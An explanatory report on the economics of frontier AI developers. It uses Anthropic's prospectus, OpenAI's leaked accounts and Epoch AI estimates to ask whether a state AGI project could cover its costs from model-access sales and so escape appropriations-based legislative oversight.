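# Could a state AGI project earn enough from model access to fund itself?

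## What it would mean for a state AI project to fund itself

A state AGI project is a government-owned or government-directed effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, though definitions vary. Frontier developers, whose models are among the most capable of their time, are mostly private companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Some writers have considered a larger role for the state. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) takes as its premise a single project under direct US government control, and the magazine Prospect has discussed proposals for the state to take stakes in the private developers.

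A legislature would ordinarily fund a public project through appropriations, which are grants of public money for a stated purpose and period. The project could also sell the use of its models, as private developers do. If it earned enough from sales, it would no longer need the grants. The amount required depends on which costs the sales have to cover, and a developer's accounts can be used to answer that in several ways.

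### How a developer earns and spends money

The main product is model access, which means customers pay to use a model that stays on the seller's computers. A customer sends in a question, a document or code and gets the model's output back.

Some customers pay by subscription. *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra, lists individual plans at $20, $100 and $200 a month, with more use allowed at higher prices. Others pay by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than an average English word. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 per million tokens the customer sends and $10 per million the model produces. For Fable 5.1, which the company sells for long and demanding projects, the prices are $10 and $50. A request with 10,000 tokens in and 1,000 out therefore costs 3 cents on Sonnet 5.5 and 15 cents on Fable 5.1.

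Those sums add up because agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps, make a new request at each step. A programming job with two hundred such requests would cost $6 or $30. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* attributes much of the company's growth to customers running more agents and each task using more tokens. Usage charges brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and subscriptions the other 21%, according to Sacra. Revenue from usage can rise very fast without any new customers, but it can also fall fast, since many of the contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

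Developers also sell through cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which offer the models to their business customers and keep part of the price. How developers record these sales affects comparisons of their revenue. Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and records the cloud company's share as a marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. US accounting rules also permit a developer to count only its own share as revenue. Suppose a customer pays $100, the cloud company keeps $20 and running the model costs $40. The developer has $40 left under either method, but its revenue is $100 under the first and $80 under the second.

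An AI developer's largest expense is compute, meaning chips and the data centres that run them. Developers use it for training, which produces a model, and for inference, which runs the finished model for users. *Anthropic更新招股书* (Lü, 2026) reports from the company's prospectus that Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure equalled 57% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Developers also pay for staff and ordinary overheads.

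Inference costs rise with sales because every extra request needs some inference, but a training run costs the same whether the model ends up with a thousand customers or a hundred million. Research, training, staff and overheads are fixed costs. A developer can cover them only by earning slightly more from each sale than it costs to serve, over a very large number of sales.

A developer can rent its compute and pay month by month, or own it and pay most of the cost before the first customer arrives. Anthropic has mostly rented. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company is now starting to buy chips for some data centres that other companies operate, and puts chips and other equipment at around 80% of a data centre's cost.

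### One year by six measures

An invented firm, Alder, shows how much the choice of measure matters. Alder sells access to a single model. Its customers pay $100 million over the year, including $12 million in December, because sales have been growing. Alder spends $40 million on running the model for those customers, $30 million on research and on training its next model, and $20 million on staff and overheads. It has rented all its computers so far, but in December it buys $60 million of chips, which will go into use in January and last five years. It also signs a four-year contract to rent more capacity at $50 million a year.

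| Measure | Definition | Alder's year |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Sales to customers during the year | $100m |
| Annualised revenue | A recent month's or quarter's sales, scaled up to a year | $12m × 12 = $144m |
| Gross margin | Share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers | (100 − 40) ÷ 100 = 60% |
| Operating profit | Revenue minus all running costs, research included, before interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments | 100 − 40 − 50 = $10m |
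| Free cash flow | Cash from operations minus capital expenditure (money spent on lasting assets such as chips, buildings and power supply) | 10 − 60 = −$50m |
| Purchase commitments | Contracts to pay for future capacity, often whether or not the buyer uses it | $200m, none of it in this year's costs |

Alder made an operating profit of $10 million this year, but it paid out $50 million more than it took in. The difference is the $60 million it spent on chips, which this year's operating profit excludes because accountants spread the price of a lasting asset over the years it is used. Next year's accounts will include a $12 million charge for the chips, a fifth of their price. If sales stay flat, that charge alone will turn the $10 million profit into a $2 million loss.

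Annualised revenue is the most flattering figure in the table and the one developers and the press quote most often. For a growing firm, it is always higher than actual sales over the past year. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue was $80 billion at the end of October 2026; the company's actual revenue for the first nine months of that year was $33.2 billion. Annualised revenue can reasonably indicate where a business is heading if nothing changes, but it is a poor guide to whether the business has covered its costs.

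The purchase commitment is easy to overlook because it costs nothing yet. If half of Alder's customers leave next year, the firm will take in $50 million and owe $50 million in rent, leaving nothing to pay employees. Developers sign such contracts partly to get a lower price. Anthropic told investors that it pays significantly more for capacity at short notice than under multi-year contracts, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Rijo gives the company's total commitments, including leases, as about $895.4 billion. That total overstates what the company firmly owes, since Lü notes that about $213.8 billion of it still depends on conditions or carries a right to terminate.

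The figures in real accounts can differ even more than Alder's. Tully calculates that Anthropic had a net loss of about $80 billion and a positive free cash flow of about $3.45 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of that loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When the company's value rises, it records a loss on the notes even though it has paid out no cash. Such a loss is very weak evidence of whether selling model access is profitable, so operating profit is the more useful figure here.

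### Three tests of rising strictness

"Paying for itself" can mean at least three things for an AI project, and Alder passes two of them.

The development test is whether a model earns back what it cost to develop. Suppose Alder spent $25 million developing its current model last year and sells access to it only this year. The model brings in $100 million and costs $40 million to serve. That leaves $60 million, more than the $25 million spent on development, so the model is a good investment on its own. But a developer that wants to stay at the frontier has to start on the next model while it is still selling this one, and the next model usually costs more. If Alder's next model cost $75 million, the $60 million would not cover it. The firm could run short of money every year it was building a model, even if each model earned back its own cost.

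A project therefore passes the running-cost test if its sales over a year cover everything the whole organisation spends on research, training, staff, overheads and serving customers. Operating profit is close to the right measure, and Alder passes by $10 million.

The full-cost test adds the chips and data centres. A single year's free cash flow is too harsh a measure for this, since a firm that buys five years' worth of chips in one December will nearly always fail it. A fairer method is to charge each year with its share of the purchase and with the cost of the money tied up in it. For Alder that might be $12 million plus $3 million in interest. The firm has $10 million to meet a charge of $15 million, so it fails, though not by much. Its break-even revenue, the yearly sales at which income equals all yearly costs including this charge, is its fixed cost plus the charge, divided by the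 gross margin:

($50m + $15m) ÷ 0.60 ≈ $108m

Sales would need to rise by only about 8%, provided the gross margin held and Alder did not decide to train a bigger model in the meantime. The second condition is harder to meet in practice. Anthropic reported its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, but Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, judged that it would need yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the cost of the computing capacity it had already agreed to buy.

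A state project can do without appropriations only if it passes the full-cost test and keeps passing it as it replaces worn-out chips. The running-cost test would be enough only for a project that rented all its compute at market prices, because the rent would include the owner's spending on chips and buildings. Passing it would mean very little for a project that got its data centres free from another department. Even a project that passes every test needs somebody to pay for its first models and chips, before it has anything to sell. So "self-funding" can only describe a project some years after its start, and a project that received a founding grant can still qualify.

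Borrowing makes this harder to see. If Alder borrows the $60 million for its chips, it ends the year with $10 million more in the bank than it started with, without a grant. That is fine if later sales repay the loan. But if sales don't grow, Alder falls about $5 million short every year and has to take new loans to service the old one, which it can do for as long as lenders are willing. Private developers can fill the same kind of gap by selling shares, as Anthropic did when it raised $65 billion in May 2026.

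With a state guarantee, a promise that the public will repay the lenders if the project cannot, lenders may keep lending for a very long time, because they are relying on the taxpayer rather than the project's sales. The guarantee costs the public something from the day the government signs it, even if no money moves. If there is a one-in-four chance that Alder collapses while it still owes the full $60 million, and the lenders would recover nothing, the expected cost to the public is $15 million. That cost does not appear in Alder's revenue or operating profit. Sales to other parts of government raise a related difficulty, since a ministry normally pays for model access out of its own appropriation.

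### Why it matters for a legislature

The power to grant or withhold money is one of a legislature's main means of controlling the executive. Under the US Constitution, money may leave the Treasury only under an appropriation made by law, so the officials who run a programme generally have to return to Congress, account for their work and accept conditions on further funding. If Congress does nothing, the money runs out. A project that lived on its sales would instead continue unless Congress passed a new law to stop it, which the president could veto. Tech Policy Press' *Anatomy of an AI Coup* argued that the Trump administration was using AI to sidestep congressional oversight of the budget, though its subject was the automation of government decisions. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* expects AI to strengthen the executive against Congress and the courts unless policy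 counteracts it, and asks how far Congress could limit government AI by attaching conditions to its purchase. It does not discuss appropriations, but purchase conditions would also be less effective if a project built its own models with its own income. According to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, legislatures often lack the access and capacity to check government AI. This makes the yearly request for money more valuable as an opportunity to ask questions.

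A state AI project may also lack the legal authority to keep and spend what it earns. US agencies must generally pay the money they receive into the Treasury unless a statute allows otherwise.

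## Whether a model earns back what it cost to develop

A state project would gain little from the authority to keep its income if its models never earned back what they cost. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic say that their companies' models do. They attribute developers' reported losses to the higher cost of the next model, which could also leave Alder short of money. If they are right, a model could earn back its cost from user fees, roughly as a toll bridge does, and a government would need new public money only when it wanted a bigger model.

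### The argument of Altman and Amodei

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in August 2025 that the company was "profitable on inference" and would be very profitable if it did not pay for training, according to Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the idea more fully that month in a conversation with Stripe co-founder John Collison. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes his example, in which a developer spends $100 million training a model in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. The developer also spends $1 billion in 2024 training a second model, which brings in $2 billion in 2025, when the developer spends $10 billion on a third. Each finished model brings in twice what it cost to train, but the developer loses $100 million in 2023, $800 million in 2024 and $8 billion in 2025 because each new model costs ten times as much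 as the last.

That version leaves out the cost of serving customers. Amodei put it in when he returned to the subject on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, using numbers that he called stylised. A model costs $1 billion to train. The next year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, a gross margin of 75%, while the developer spends $10 billion on its successor. The same sales then give two very different results:

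- Over the model's life: $4bn − $1bn inference − $1bn training = a profit of $2bn
- In the developer's accounts for that year: $4bn − $1bn inference − $10bn for the next model = a loss of $7bn

The reasoning has four steps.

1. Customers pay more for a model's output than it costs to run the model for them.
2. Over the months in which the model sells, that difference adds up to more than the model cost to develop.
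3. The developer still loses money each year, because the next model costs several times as much.
4. Development costs will eventually stop rising so fast, and the profit on each model will then appear in the yearly accounts.

A model can pay for itself in a year when its developer loses money. Suppose a model earns a gross profit of *m* times its development cost, and in the same year the developer spends *k* times that cost on its successor. The model has paid for itself if *m* is greater than 1, but the developer makes a profit that year only if *m* is greater than *k*. In Amodei's podcast example, *m* is 3 and *k* is 10. He also says the industry's compute is growing about threefold a year. If development costs grew at that rate, the developer in his example would break even.

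Amodei thinks the growth in costs could end in two ways. Models may reach the largest size that anyone can afford, which would leave a big and profitable business. Or they may stop improving, in which case the developer writes off one very expensive model and the business returns to its earlier scale. In an interview quoted by Search Engine Journal, Altman said that as OpenAI grows, inference will take up an increasing share of its computers until it "eventually subsumes the training expense".

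Amodei gives another round-number example, for a project that has levelled off. A developer spends $100 billion a year on compute, half on training and half on inference. The inference half supports $150 billion of sales, leaving a profit of $50 billion. Leaving aside staff and other costs, the developer makes a profit if its gross margin (here 67%) exceeds the share of compute that goes to training (here 50%). With a gross margin of 30%, it would make a profit only if less than 30% of its compute went to training.

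### GPT-5 as a test case

These numbers are hypothetical. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimated the actual figures for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. They published the study through the research institute Epoch AI in January 2026 and revised it in March, mainly to raise their estimate of inference costs in light of new information.

OpenAI does not publish sales or costs for single models. Sevilla and colleagues therefore counted everything the company sold while GPT-5 was its main model, from 7 August until OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. This includes sales of older models such as GPT-4o. According to press reports, OpenAI's revenue was just over $1 billion in July and about $1.7 billion a month by the end of the year. An average of nearly $1.5 billion a month over four months gives about $6 billion.

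Sevilla and colleagues estimate the inference cost for the GPT-5 period from OpenAI's figures for all of 2025. OpenAI reportedly had a gross margin of 33% on revenue of $13.1 billion that year, which implies that it spent about $8.8 billion on running its models. They assign a share of this cost to the GPT-5 period in proportion to revenue and add a little for servers and networking, which comes to a bit over $4 billion. The gross profit was therefore around $2 billion and the margin about 30%, with a 90% confidence interval of 25% to 45%.

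But staff who worked on serving customers cost about $1 billion over the period, sales and marketing $0.5 billion, and legal, office and administrative costs $0.2 billion. After these costs, the central estimate is a margin of −5% before any research spending, with a range from −30% to 10%. OpenAI also owed Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, but Sevilla and colleagues leave that out because the deal is specific to OpenAI.

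So Altman's remark about inference holds up, but his claim that OpenAI would be very profitable without training does not. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which reached the press after the study, support this. Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reports revenue of $13.07 billion, cost of revenue of $7.5 billion, sales and marketing expenses of $5.73 billion and administrative expenses of $1.57 billion. That is a loss of about $1.7 billion before research spending. Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public*, notes that the Financial Times independently verified the documents.

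Altman may have meant a narrower measure. OpenAI tracks a "compute margin", which Fortune (2025) describes as the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users. This leaves out the cost of serving free users. Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing, and Sevilla and colleagues estimate that free users account for 40% to 50% of the inference bill.

The development cost is harder to estimate. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research and development in 2025, including $8.3 billion on compute and $4.6 billion on staff. For GPT-5's development, they count only what OpenAI spent between the release of its earlier reasoning model o3 on 16 April and the launch of GPT-5 on 7 August. Because spending was rising through the year, they assign about 35% of the year's total, or roughly $5 billion, to those months. GPT-5 earned $2 billion, about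 two-fifths of its development cost, so *m* is about 0.4, compared with 3 in Amodei's example.

### How far the result depends on the choices behind it

The $5 billion figure depends on which work is counted. OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, o1 in particular, probably contributed to GPT-5, and some of its failed experiments may have too. OpenAI was also developing GPT-5.1 while GPT-5 was on sale, and the study counts GPT-5.1's revenue but not the cost of that work. Including all of this would raise the cost. But some of the research from those four months will help later models, so part of its cost ought to be assigned to those models. There is no correct way to divide a cost that several products share, but showing that GPT-5 broke even this way would require assigning 60% of the $5 billion to its successors and adding nothing from before April.

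The length of the selling period matters just as much. GPT-5 earned a gross profit of about $0.5 billion a month, so it needed ten months to recover $5 billion, but it had only four. Sevilla and colleagues considered treating GPT-5.2 as a continuation of the same model. That adds about $2 billion of gross profit by early March 2026, for a total of $4 billion, but it also adds at least two months of research at more than $1 billion a month, which raises the cost above $7 billion. They acknowledge that three more months of sales might have covered the difference.

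If about half of the inference bill went on free users, excluding that cost raises the gross profit for the period to around $4 billion, which is still short of $5 billion. OpenAI could not simply have stopped serving those users and kept the savings, because the free service is, according to Sevilla and colleagues, its main form of advertising.

In the audited accounts, research and development came to $19.18 billion, well above the study's $15 billion, while the cost of revenue was lower than the study's figure for inference. Applying the same method to these figures gives a development cost of about $6.7 billion and a gross profit of about $2.6 billion, so gross profit again covers about two-fifths of the development cost. This gross profit may be too high, because OpenAI seems to record some of the cost of free users as marketing.

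The estimate for GPT-5 therefore looks fairly solid, but it is much less clear that GPT-5 is typical. The best evidence that it isn't comes from Anthropic. *AI: Anthropic's S-1* (Parekh, 2026) reports, based on the company's prospectus, that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in early 2025, and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. These figures include compute for research as well as for customers. Anthropic's revenue in that second quarter was $11.6 billion, so it had about $6 billion left after paying for all its compute. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training compute in all of 2025.

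The models Anthropic sold that spring very probably earned back what they cost to develop, although Anthropic does not publish costs for each model and some of the research behind them took place in early 2026. Its compute costs were four times those of a year earlier, but its revenue had grown almost fifteenfold. Rijo reports that the company as a whole made a small operating profit that quarter and a loss in the next.

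### Why models lose value quickly

GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model for four months, and Sevilla and colleagues judge that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three. They compare frontier models to infrastructure that wears out very fast. A model's files still give the same answers a year later, but customers will pay less for those answers once something better or cheaper is available.

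Sales growth can slow quickly even for a developer that is still releasing new models. Anthropic's sales rose by a little under half in the third quarter of 2026, after more than doubling in the quarter before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown largely to the company's standing against its rivals, since users disliked several of its new models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra, though he also mentions claims of a seasonal dip. Anthropic was still growing fast, but a developer with nothing new to sell would presumably have done worse.

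Expensive models face competition from cheaper ones. In June 2026 the head of one business customer told Axios (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026) that the risk of firms switching to cheaper models was "existential" and that some open-source ones were as good. Developers of open-weight models publish files that anyone can download and run, so a customer pays only for computing. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* describes this competition as the main gap in Amodei's argument. If a free model matches a $10 billion one after six months, the expensive model may not have had time to earn back its cost.

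For now, customers pay a large premium for the best models. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) lists July 2026 prices from $4.25 per million output tokens for Muse Spark 1.1 to $50 for Claude Mythos 5. PitchBook explains that the price of a token is a poor guide to the price of a finished task. An agent that fails and has to repeat its steps can use up whatever its cheap tokens saved. Customers are therefore paying the premium for reliability, and it should last only as long as cheaper models remain less reliable.

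Falling inference costs can raise or lower a developer's profit. Sevilla and colleagues write that better methods could make models many times cheaper to run each year. Suppose a developer charges $10 for a unit of output that costs $4 to produce, and the cost falls to $1. If the price holds, its gross profit rises from $6 to $9. But if rivals make the same savings and competition pushes the price down to $2, the gross profit falls to $1, and the developer has to sell six times as much to earn what it earned before. The analyst Harrison Rolfes told Morningstar that Anthropic can outrun falling prices if use of its models grows faster than the price per token declines. Such growth is reasonable to expect when people keep finding new uses for a developer's models, but harder to expect for an old model.

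A developer that stopped building new models and only sold access to its current ones would save its research budget, which accounts for most of a frontier developer's losses. But Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Amodei, thought such a company would make a profit "for two months" and then lose its lead and its margins. Amodei agreed that it would fall behind and have no demand.

Two months may be too pessimistic, but a model could fail to recover its development cost even if the decline is slower. Suppose GPT-5's gross profit of $0.5 billion a month halves at regular intervals once the improvements stop. The total the model can ever earn is then $0.5 billion multiplied by the number of months profit takes to halve, divided by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). That total is about $2.2 billion if profit halves every three months and about $4.3 billion if it halves every six. Recovering $5 billion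 would require a halving time of about seven months, even before paying any staff.

Patel raised the related objection that the industry could never settle as Amodei describes if a developer's margin depends on being ahead of the alternatives, because the margin would disappear when progress stopped. Amodei replied that development spending can level off while progress continues, since developers would keep finding better methods for roughly the same money each year. He also expects margins to survive because entry is so expensive. With only three or four sellers, each offering a somewhat different product, competition should not drive profits to zero, and he points to cloud computing as an industry where it has not.

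This defence seems plausible, but it applies only to developers that keep spending. Amodei adds that a new entrant lowers everyone's margins, and a state project that sold to the public would be a new entrant.

### What the development money buys

Epoch AI has broken down the spending of Anthropic and of two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their finances when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The Anthropic figures come from press reports of the company's own projections, so they are less certain.

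| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4,500m | $53m | $27m |
| Total expenses | $9,700m | $314m | $312m |
| Research compute | $4,100m (42%) | $142m (45%) | $183m (59%) |
| Inference | $2,700m (28%) | $38m (12%) | $9m (3%) |
| Staff | $2,900m (30%), with other costs | $48m (15%) | $72m (23%) |
| Other | included above | $86m (27%) | $48m (15%) |
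| Revenue left after inference | $1,800m | $15m | $18m |

Research compute was the largest expense for all three, and most of it did not go into producing the models they released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much went on final training runs, the computations that produce a finished model. For the Chinese companies, they took total research compute spending from the listing documents. They then estimated the number of calculations used to produce each released model, converted that into hours of chip time, and priced each hour at $1.50 to $3.00.

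Final training runs used 12.3% of research compute at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Epoch earlier estimated the share for OpenAI in 2024 at 9.6%, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. The rest goes to smaller experiments, generating training data, and unreleased models. The error bars are wide. A single video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's training total, and without the Hailuo family the company's share drops to around 12%.

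This matters for Amodei's example because he does not say what his $1 billion includes. If it covers all of development, the model's $3 billion gross profit exceeds its cost by $2 billion. If it covers only the final run, and the final run is a tenth of research compute, then the compute behind the model cost $10 billion, far more than the gross profit. With a $1 billion final run, the model would break even only if that run were at least a third of research compute, a share none of the three companies reached. A government's budget could easily contain the same ambiguity, since published figures for the "cost of training" a model often refer to the final run alone.

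### Whether a follower's savings make up for its lower prices

If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a developer that lets others find out first should be able to save most of it. Denain and Wu describe several ways to do this. Sometimes it helps just to know that something is possible. A follower can also read published research, pick up rumours, study how a leading model behaves, or train its own model on the leading model's output, which researchers call distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of distilling Claude through more than 13 million exchanges.

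A follower that skips experiments should spend a larger share of its research compute on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and with only three companies to compare, Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion. The absolute savings are clear, since on a yearly basis MiniMax spent about a twentieth as much on research compute as Anthropic, and Z.ai about a tenth.

Their revenue was lower by much more. MiniMax's annualized revenue was about a sixtieth of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, and Z.ai's was about an eightieth. For each dollar spent on research compute, Anthropic had 44 cents left from sales after paying for inference, while the two followers had about 10 or 11 cents. Z.ai kept about two-thirds of its revenue after inference, compared with Anthropic's 40%, but it sold far too little to cover its research compute. At their margins, MiniMax and Z.ai would each have needed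 roughly ten times their revenue to cover research compute alone.

Suppose a follower could copy perfectly and pay only for final training runs. On Denain and Wu's percentages, those runs would have cost MiniMax about $32 million over a year and Z.ai about $27 million. After paying for inference, MiniMax had about $20 million left, annualized, and Z.ai about $36 million. Z.ai could therefore have paid for its final runs, while MiniMax could not. But Z.ai would not have had enough left to pay its staff, who cost $72 million in six months.

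MiniMax and Z.ai are young companies, and their accounts stop in the middle or autumn of 2025. Anthropic's figures also looked bad early that year, but within eighteen months its sales had overtaken its compute costs. MiniMax or Z.ai might do the same. But Anthropic did it with models that customers would pay a premium for, and a follower by definition can't charge one. A state project that began several years behind the private developers would start as a follower. Its research would cost much less than the leaders' but, on this evidence, its sales still wouldn't cover that cost.

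## Whether yearly sales cover yearly running costs

The leading developers sell far more than MiniMax or Z.ai and charge higher prices, so they have a better chance of covering a year's research, staff, marketing and other running costs from that year's sales. Anthropic and OpenAI are the most useful examples because they do little besides build models and sell access to them. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic took in 96 cents for every dollar it spent. OpenAI took in about 44 cents per dollar in the second and third quarters, but its spending figure leaves out part of what it paid its staff.

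Anthropic's figures come from its prospectus, which a US company must file before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed the prospectus, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and added the third quarter in an amendment, the *S-1/A-1*, on 2 November. Rijo notes that the 2026 quarters are unaudited, but a company is liable to investors for false statements in a prospectus. OpenAI is private and does not publish accounts. Its figures for 2024 and 2025 come from leaked audited accounts, and its 2026 figures come mostly from investor documents that the Wall Street Journal saw.

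### Three quarters side by side

| 2026, $ billions | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | | | |
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Other running costs | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Adjusted operating profit or loss | −0.6 | +2.2 | +2.5 |
| **OpenAI** | | | |
| Revenue | 5.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
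| Adjusted operating loss | – | −10.1 | −10.9 |

Anthropic's revenue and operating results are from Rijo, and its compute costs are from Tully and Lü. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second quarter. The OpenAI figures are from Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Dina reports that revenue grew 18% in the second quarter, which puts first-quarter revenue at about $5.7 billion.

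"Adjusted" results leave out expenses that a company considers unusual or did not pay in cash, and each company chooses which expenses to leave out. Anthropic excludes stock pay (shares given to employees as part of their wages), non-cash gifts to charity and settlement costs, according to Lü. OpenAI also excludes stock pay, which was $2.6 billion in the third quarter, the Chinese financial news site 金融界 reports in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. Including it raises OpenAI's loss for the quarter from $10.9 billion to $13.5 billion.

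There is some case for leaving stock pay out of a private company's costs, since it uses no cash and the other shareholders bear the expense. A government agency has no shares to give, so it would have to pay its engineers in cash or hire people who would work for less. The unadjusted results, which include stock pay, are therefore the better guide to whether a state project could cover its costs.

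On that basis, Anthropic has covered its running costs in one quarter, the second of 2026, which MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports was its only profitable quarter of the past seven. Over the first nine months of 2026, the company had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion.

Anthropic's sales have still grown much faster than its compute spending since 2025. In the last quarter of that year, it collected 67 cents in sales for every dollar it spent on compute, according to Tully. In the first quarter of 2026 it collected about $1.40, and in the second $2.08. From the first quarter to the second, revenue rose by 144%, while compute and other running costs each rose by about two-thirds.

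### What turned Anthropic's profit into a loss

In the third quarter, revenue grew by 47%, but compute costs grew by 78%, rising from 48% to 58% of revenue. Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts and $2.0 billion of charges for a donation-matching programme, according to the amended prospectus quoted by Rijo.

Short-term compute cost $5.0 billion, half of the quarter's compute bill. Anthropic would have had to pay most of that under any contract, and could have avoided only the premium over multi-year contracts. Long-term contracts would have eliminated the $567 million operating loss if they had supplied the same capacity for about 11% less. Anthropic describes the premium only as significant, but if it was a fifth or a quarter, it alone was larger than the loss.

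A developer rents computing capacity at short notice when demand exceeds its plans, and Anthropic's sales had more than doubled in the previous quarter. The company expects to replace this expensive capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as its own dedicated infrastructure comes into use (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That should help, but a developer may well have to pay the premium for short-notice capacity again whenever demand exceeds its plans. It can avoid the premium only by reserving more capacity in advance, which means paying for idle computers if demand falls short.

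The donation charge is much less relevant to a state project, which would have no reason to match its employees' gifts to charity as Anthropic does. Anthropic recorded $2.0 billion for this matching without paying out any cash that quarter. Without the charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion in the quarter, or 8% of revenue, and about $0.7 billion over the nine months, or 2%.

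If compute had stayed at 48% of revenue, it would have cost $1.7 billion less. Anthropic would still have made a profit with either the higher compute costs or the donation charge alone, but not with both.

Price cuts also reduced the result. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion, so without the cuts it might have risen by $6.0 billion, or 52% instead of 47%. That assumes customers would have bought as much at the old prices, which is doubtful, since companies cut prices to sell more. But the $600 million is slightly larger than the quarter's operating loss, so a 3% difference in average price was enough to decide whether the company broke even.

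Anthropic's adjusted figures leave out the donation charge but include the expensive compute. Adjusted profit fell from 19% to 15% of revenue, but rose from about $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion because sales were much larger.

### The $104 billion net loss

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, though its operating loss was only $1.26 billion. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that $94 billion of the net loss was an accounting adjustment related to financing agreements. Most of the remaining $10 billion also arose outside the company's operations.

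The adjustment comes from Anthropic's convertible notes. Suppose an investor lends a young company $10 million in return for a note that the investor can exchange for a million shares, each worth $10. If the shares rise to $90, the investor could exchange the note for shares worth $90 million. The company therefore records a debt of $90 million and a loss of $80 million, though it has paid no cash. When the investor takes the shares, the debt disappears and the other shareholders own a smaller part of the company.

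Those shareholders do bear a cost, but a state project that raised no money this way would not. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's notes have in effect already become shares.

OpenAI's headline losses include the same kind of item. In 2025 it recorded a loss of $41.55 billion from revaluing convertible interests and warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price. According to Zitron, this brought the net loss to $60.35 billion. OpenAI assigned part of that to other owners, which left the $38.5 billion that appears in most reports. Its operating loss was $20.9 billion. The net loss therefore greatly overstates what both companies spent beyond their sales, but OpenAI's operating loss is still very large.

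### Cash coming in

Mowshowitz calls Anthropic profitable because its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. The company also had an operating loss of $693 million in those six months, and both figures can be right.

Some of the expenses behind the operating loss did not use cash. Anthropic's adjusted result for the half-year excludes $2.3 billion of costs, much of it stock pay. Anthropic also earned $1.1 billion in interest, which counts towards cash flow but not operating profit. If none of the excluded costs required cash, adding these two items to the $0.7 billion loss gives an inflow of $2.7 billion. The other $1.2 billion probably comes from depreciation on equipment bought earlier and from timing, since cash arrives before the sale is counted when customers pay in advance, and stays with the company longer when suppliers bill later.

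In *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, the investor and writer Kedrosky (2026) focuses his criticism on Anthropic's interest income. He describes the company as a bank with a money-losing AI business on the side, because it earned more in interest during the half-year than it lost on operations. Investors had supplied most of the $112 billion of cash and $19 billion of short-term investments that earned this interest, and he expects the interest to fall to nothing as the company spends the money.

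He is right that interest on investors' money doesn't show whether model access is profitable. But his objection applies only to the cash flow figure, since the operating result already excludes interest. Removing the interest and treating the excluded costs as if Anthropic had paid them in cash would reduce the half-year's $3.9 billion inflow to about $0.5 billion. By this rough estimate, a state project with the same sales and costs would have come close to breaking even.

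### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI has never been close to covering its running costs. The audited accounts that Zitron published show how the gap developed.

| OpenAI, $ billions | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |
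| Operating loss per dollar of revenue | $2.37 | $1.60 |

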